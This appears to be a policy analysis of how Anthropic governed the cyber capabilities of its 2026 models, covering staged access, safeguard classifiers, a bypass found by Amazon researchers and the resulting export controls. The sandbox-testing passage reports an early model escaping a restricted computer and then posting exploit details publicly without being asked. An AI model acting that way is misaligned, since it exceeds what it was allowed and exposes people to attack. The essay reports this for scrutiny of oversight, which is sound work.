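The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they may simply have searched much harder. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false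 alarms and judging better which flaws matter. Opus 4.6 could already find flaws but rarely exploit them, so the jump came in exploiting them.

### Did the policy play any part in the decision?

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the card that its decision to hold back Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It assessed the model against the dangers in the policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It judged that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. With its existing biology safeguards in place, Anthropic could probably have sold Mythos Preview to the public without breaking the policy.

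In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one reading of the footnote was that the policy had failed to gate the release. A commenter called this too pessimistic, because Anthropic might only have meant that the model posed a specific threat, not a general one. That may be what Anthropic meant, but the specific threat was serious enough that Anthropic, for the first time, published a system card for a model it did not make generally available. Its policy on catastrophic risk had no bearing on that choice.

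Restricting customer access also doesn't address the risks of using the model inside Anthropic. Before letting staff use an early version widely, the company held its first 24-hour alignment review to check that the model would not damage internal systems. In later testing, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a restricted computer and message the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. The policy does cover this kind of danger, under its threshold for sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic rated that risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

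### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms restrict them to cybersecurity work. Because Anthropic had vetted the partners, it monitored their use for misuse but did not block anything.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May, it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. The limit on progress was now how fast people could check, disclose and patch them. Glasswing is the best evidence so far for Anthropic's 2024 argument that strong cyber models might help defenders. It also shows a weakness in that argument, because defenders benefit only once the flaws are fixed.

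Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) put the total at more than 200 companies and governments, and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. Access is probably valuable to a security company regardless of its effect on public safety, and Anthropic decides who gets it.

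### Where do the system cards now put cyber?

In earlier cards, Anthropic often presented cyber as one of the areas its policy covered. It now reports cyber in a separate chapter. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, from 28 May, the "RSP evaluations" cover only chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. This arrangement is more accurate, but the cyber chapter contains only scores and a description of the safeguards. It gives no conclusion about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although Anthropic gave one for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

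Anthropic dropped Cybench from this card and ran other tests with its safeguards on and off:

| Test | Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, safeguards on | Mythos Preview, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced on the first try | 78.8% | 1.0% | 83.1% |
| Firefox: full working exploits | 8.8% | 0% | 70.8% |

Anthropic had rerun the Firefox test, so the figure for Mythos Preview differs slightly from April's. Opus 4.8 was almost as good as Mythos Preview at triggering a flaw from a description, but far worse at turning a flaw into an attack. In May 2026, that second gap made up most of the measured difference between Opus 4.8, which was generally available, and Mythos Preview, which only a few could use.

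The next card, from 9 June, covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In it, Anthropic sets out the two cyber tiers of its Frontier Compliance Framework:

- **Tier 1:** the model gives meaningful technical help with cyber operations that use known methods, but large operations still depend on people.
- **Tier 2:** the model runs operations completely and autonomously, develops new offensive capabilities, and adapts to keep its access.

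Anthropic placed Mythos 5, its strongest hacking model at the time, in Tier 1. That placement is defensible, since nobody had shown a Claude model running a large attack on a defended network on its own. But Tier 2 requires much more than the 2024 entry, which described a model that could "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated attacks. A model could have every ability in the old entry, write new exploits without help, and still be in Tier 1.

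The tiers help determine which protections Anthropic must develop before a broad release. Anthropic wrote that it had "chosen" to go further for Mythos 5 because the test results were so strong. It evidently thought acting only at Tier 2 would be too late.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards on Mythos 5 and offered it only to Glasswing partners, while it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. A week earlier, CyberScoop had reported that Anthropic would not release models of this class to the public because it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release them publicly eventually, and in the month before the launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

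Fable 5's safeguards work in two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, and the two results together determine whether to block the request. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. The safeguards consistently blocked requests in Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

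After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories it uses to sort requests. The Opus 4.8 card listed three categories, with a single one for ordinary dual use, or work that can serve either attack or defence.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
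| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, patching, analysing logs and existing malware | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

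For Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block all three examples in the 2024 entry. It classes exploit chains and intrusions as high-risk dual use, and malware as prohibited, along with techniques that make an intrusion hard to detect. Under "destructive impact" it lists extortion by encryption, wiping data, defacement, sabotage and denial of service, and it lists the removal of stolen data separately. Anthropic may have meant the same thing by "destructive" in 2024, in which case the espionage campaign of September 2025 would have fallen outside the entry.

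The line between high-risk and low-risk work moves over time because Anthropic wants to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find. The blocked category therefore shrinks whenever a competitor's model improves. Small increases could add up unnoticed this way, which is why Anthropic's policy uses a fixed 2023 baseline for weapons. But if attackers can already find a flaw with a rival's model, refusing to find it mainly hurts the people who would have fixed it, so a moving baseline is reasonable for finding flaws. It would be much riskier for writing exploits, which Anthropic blocks regardless of what other models can do.

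### What do the safeguards cost legitimate users?

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it expected to be harmless. This "safety margin", as Anthropic calls it, is much larger than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to be allowed. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might also go to the weaker model.

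The safeguards cut Opus 4.8's success at reproducing known flaws from 78.8% to 1.0%. This also affects defenders, who reproduce flaws to check that a patch works, for instance. Professionals blocked by the safeguards can apply for an exemption through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. At Fable 5's launch, though, Anthropic directed them to Opus 4.8 for this work, so a verified tester outside Glasswing had to use a model much weaker at hacking.

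The blocks soon became stricter. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using them, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including competitors', could find the same software flaws, and classed the bypass as minor.

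The government approved Mythos 5's return for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reported this side effect. Anthropic's announcement did not give the rate of mistaken blocks, so outsiders cannot judge how much work the classifier affects. By Anthropic's own account, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, but the fix for it disrupts ordinary programmers' work.

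The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how far a bypass takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easily they can obtain and use it. In Anthropic's example, a bypass that gets a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

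Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe bypasses of its cyber safeguards as soon as it confirmed their severity. It therefore has a graded scale for failures of those safeguards, but its policy still has no such scale for the cyber capability they are meant to restrict.

### Later models and the cryptography findings

Anthropic deliberately left out cyber training for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, whereas in 2025 it had worked on Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and fix software flaws. Leaving out such training probably slows a model's progress at hacking but cannot stop it. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which the company has strong reasons to keep improving.

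In October, Anthropic split its Cyber Verification Program into three access levels, so security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. All three offer Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks. Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access level. The terms also cover new models, which should include the 5.2 models that followed. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a related fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software.

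On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and left out their methods, and they told the US government before making the announcement. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

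The 2024 entry was not written with this kind of result in mind. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption could affect far more systems than any single software flaw, yet it is not an exploit chain, a piece of malware or an intrusion. It is also harder to repair, because everyone who uses a weak algorithm has to replace it. Keeping the weakness secret gives them time to do so, but two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third with similar models could too.

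### Is this the tiered access that the 2024 entry mentioned?

The entry said only that Anthropic was considering tiered access or phased release for models with advanced cyber ability. In 2026 it did both. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April and about 150 more from June, then released a model of the same class to the public with its hacking abilities blocked. The October programme added formal access levels for verified professionals.

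The measures also weaken one of Anthropic's reasons for leaving out a threshold, that it did not know what safeguards a threshold should require. By mid-2026 its safeguards included vetted access, real-time blocking, a weaker fallback model and monitoring of trusted users. It had not yet said how capable a model must be before these become compulsory, but its treatment of Mythos Preview suggests the threshold could be the ability to reliably write its own exploits for real software.

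Anthropic makes most of these decisions itself. It chooses the partners, sets the size of the safety margin and defines the categories. For the dangers its policy covers, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination about a model's risk, but Anthropic did not name anyone with that role for cyber when it explained why it held back Mythos Preview. In June, after the release, the US government overruled the company on access by foreigners. Anthropic has since asked for a transparent process with rules that apply to all leading developers.

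Very little would bind Anthropic to keep the measures:

- **The policy.** It does not mention them, and Anthropic left cyber out of the main threat models in its August 2026 Risk Report. The policy does commit Anthropic to protecting model weights from theft, but for other reasons, such as the danger of biological weapons.
- **The compliance framework.** California can fine Anthropic for breaking it. But Anthropic described the blocks on Fable 5 as a choice that went beyond what Tier 1 called for, so removing them would probably not be a breach.
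- **Promises to the US government.** In June, Anthropic promised early access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses and staff to support government testing. These promises would help officials notice if the company weakened its safeguards, but they do not forbid it.

Anthropic has commercial reasons both to tighten and to loosen its restrictions. A serious attack carried out with Claude would damage the company, while customers whose harmless requests keep getting blocked have a reason to leave. Anthropic has said that it may add or remove items in the prohibited category, and that the classifiers may change in response to feedback.
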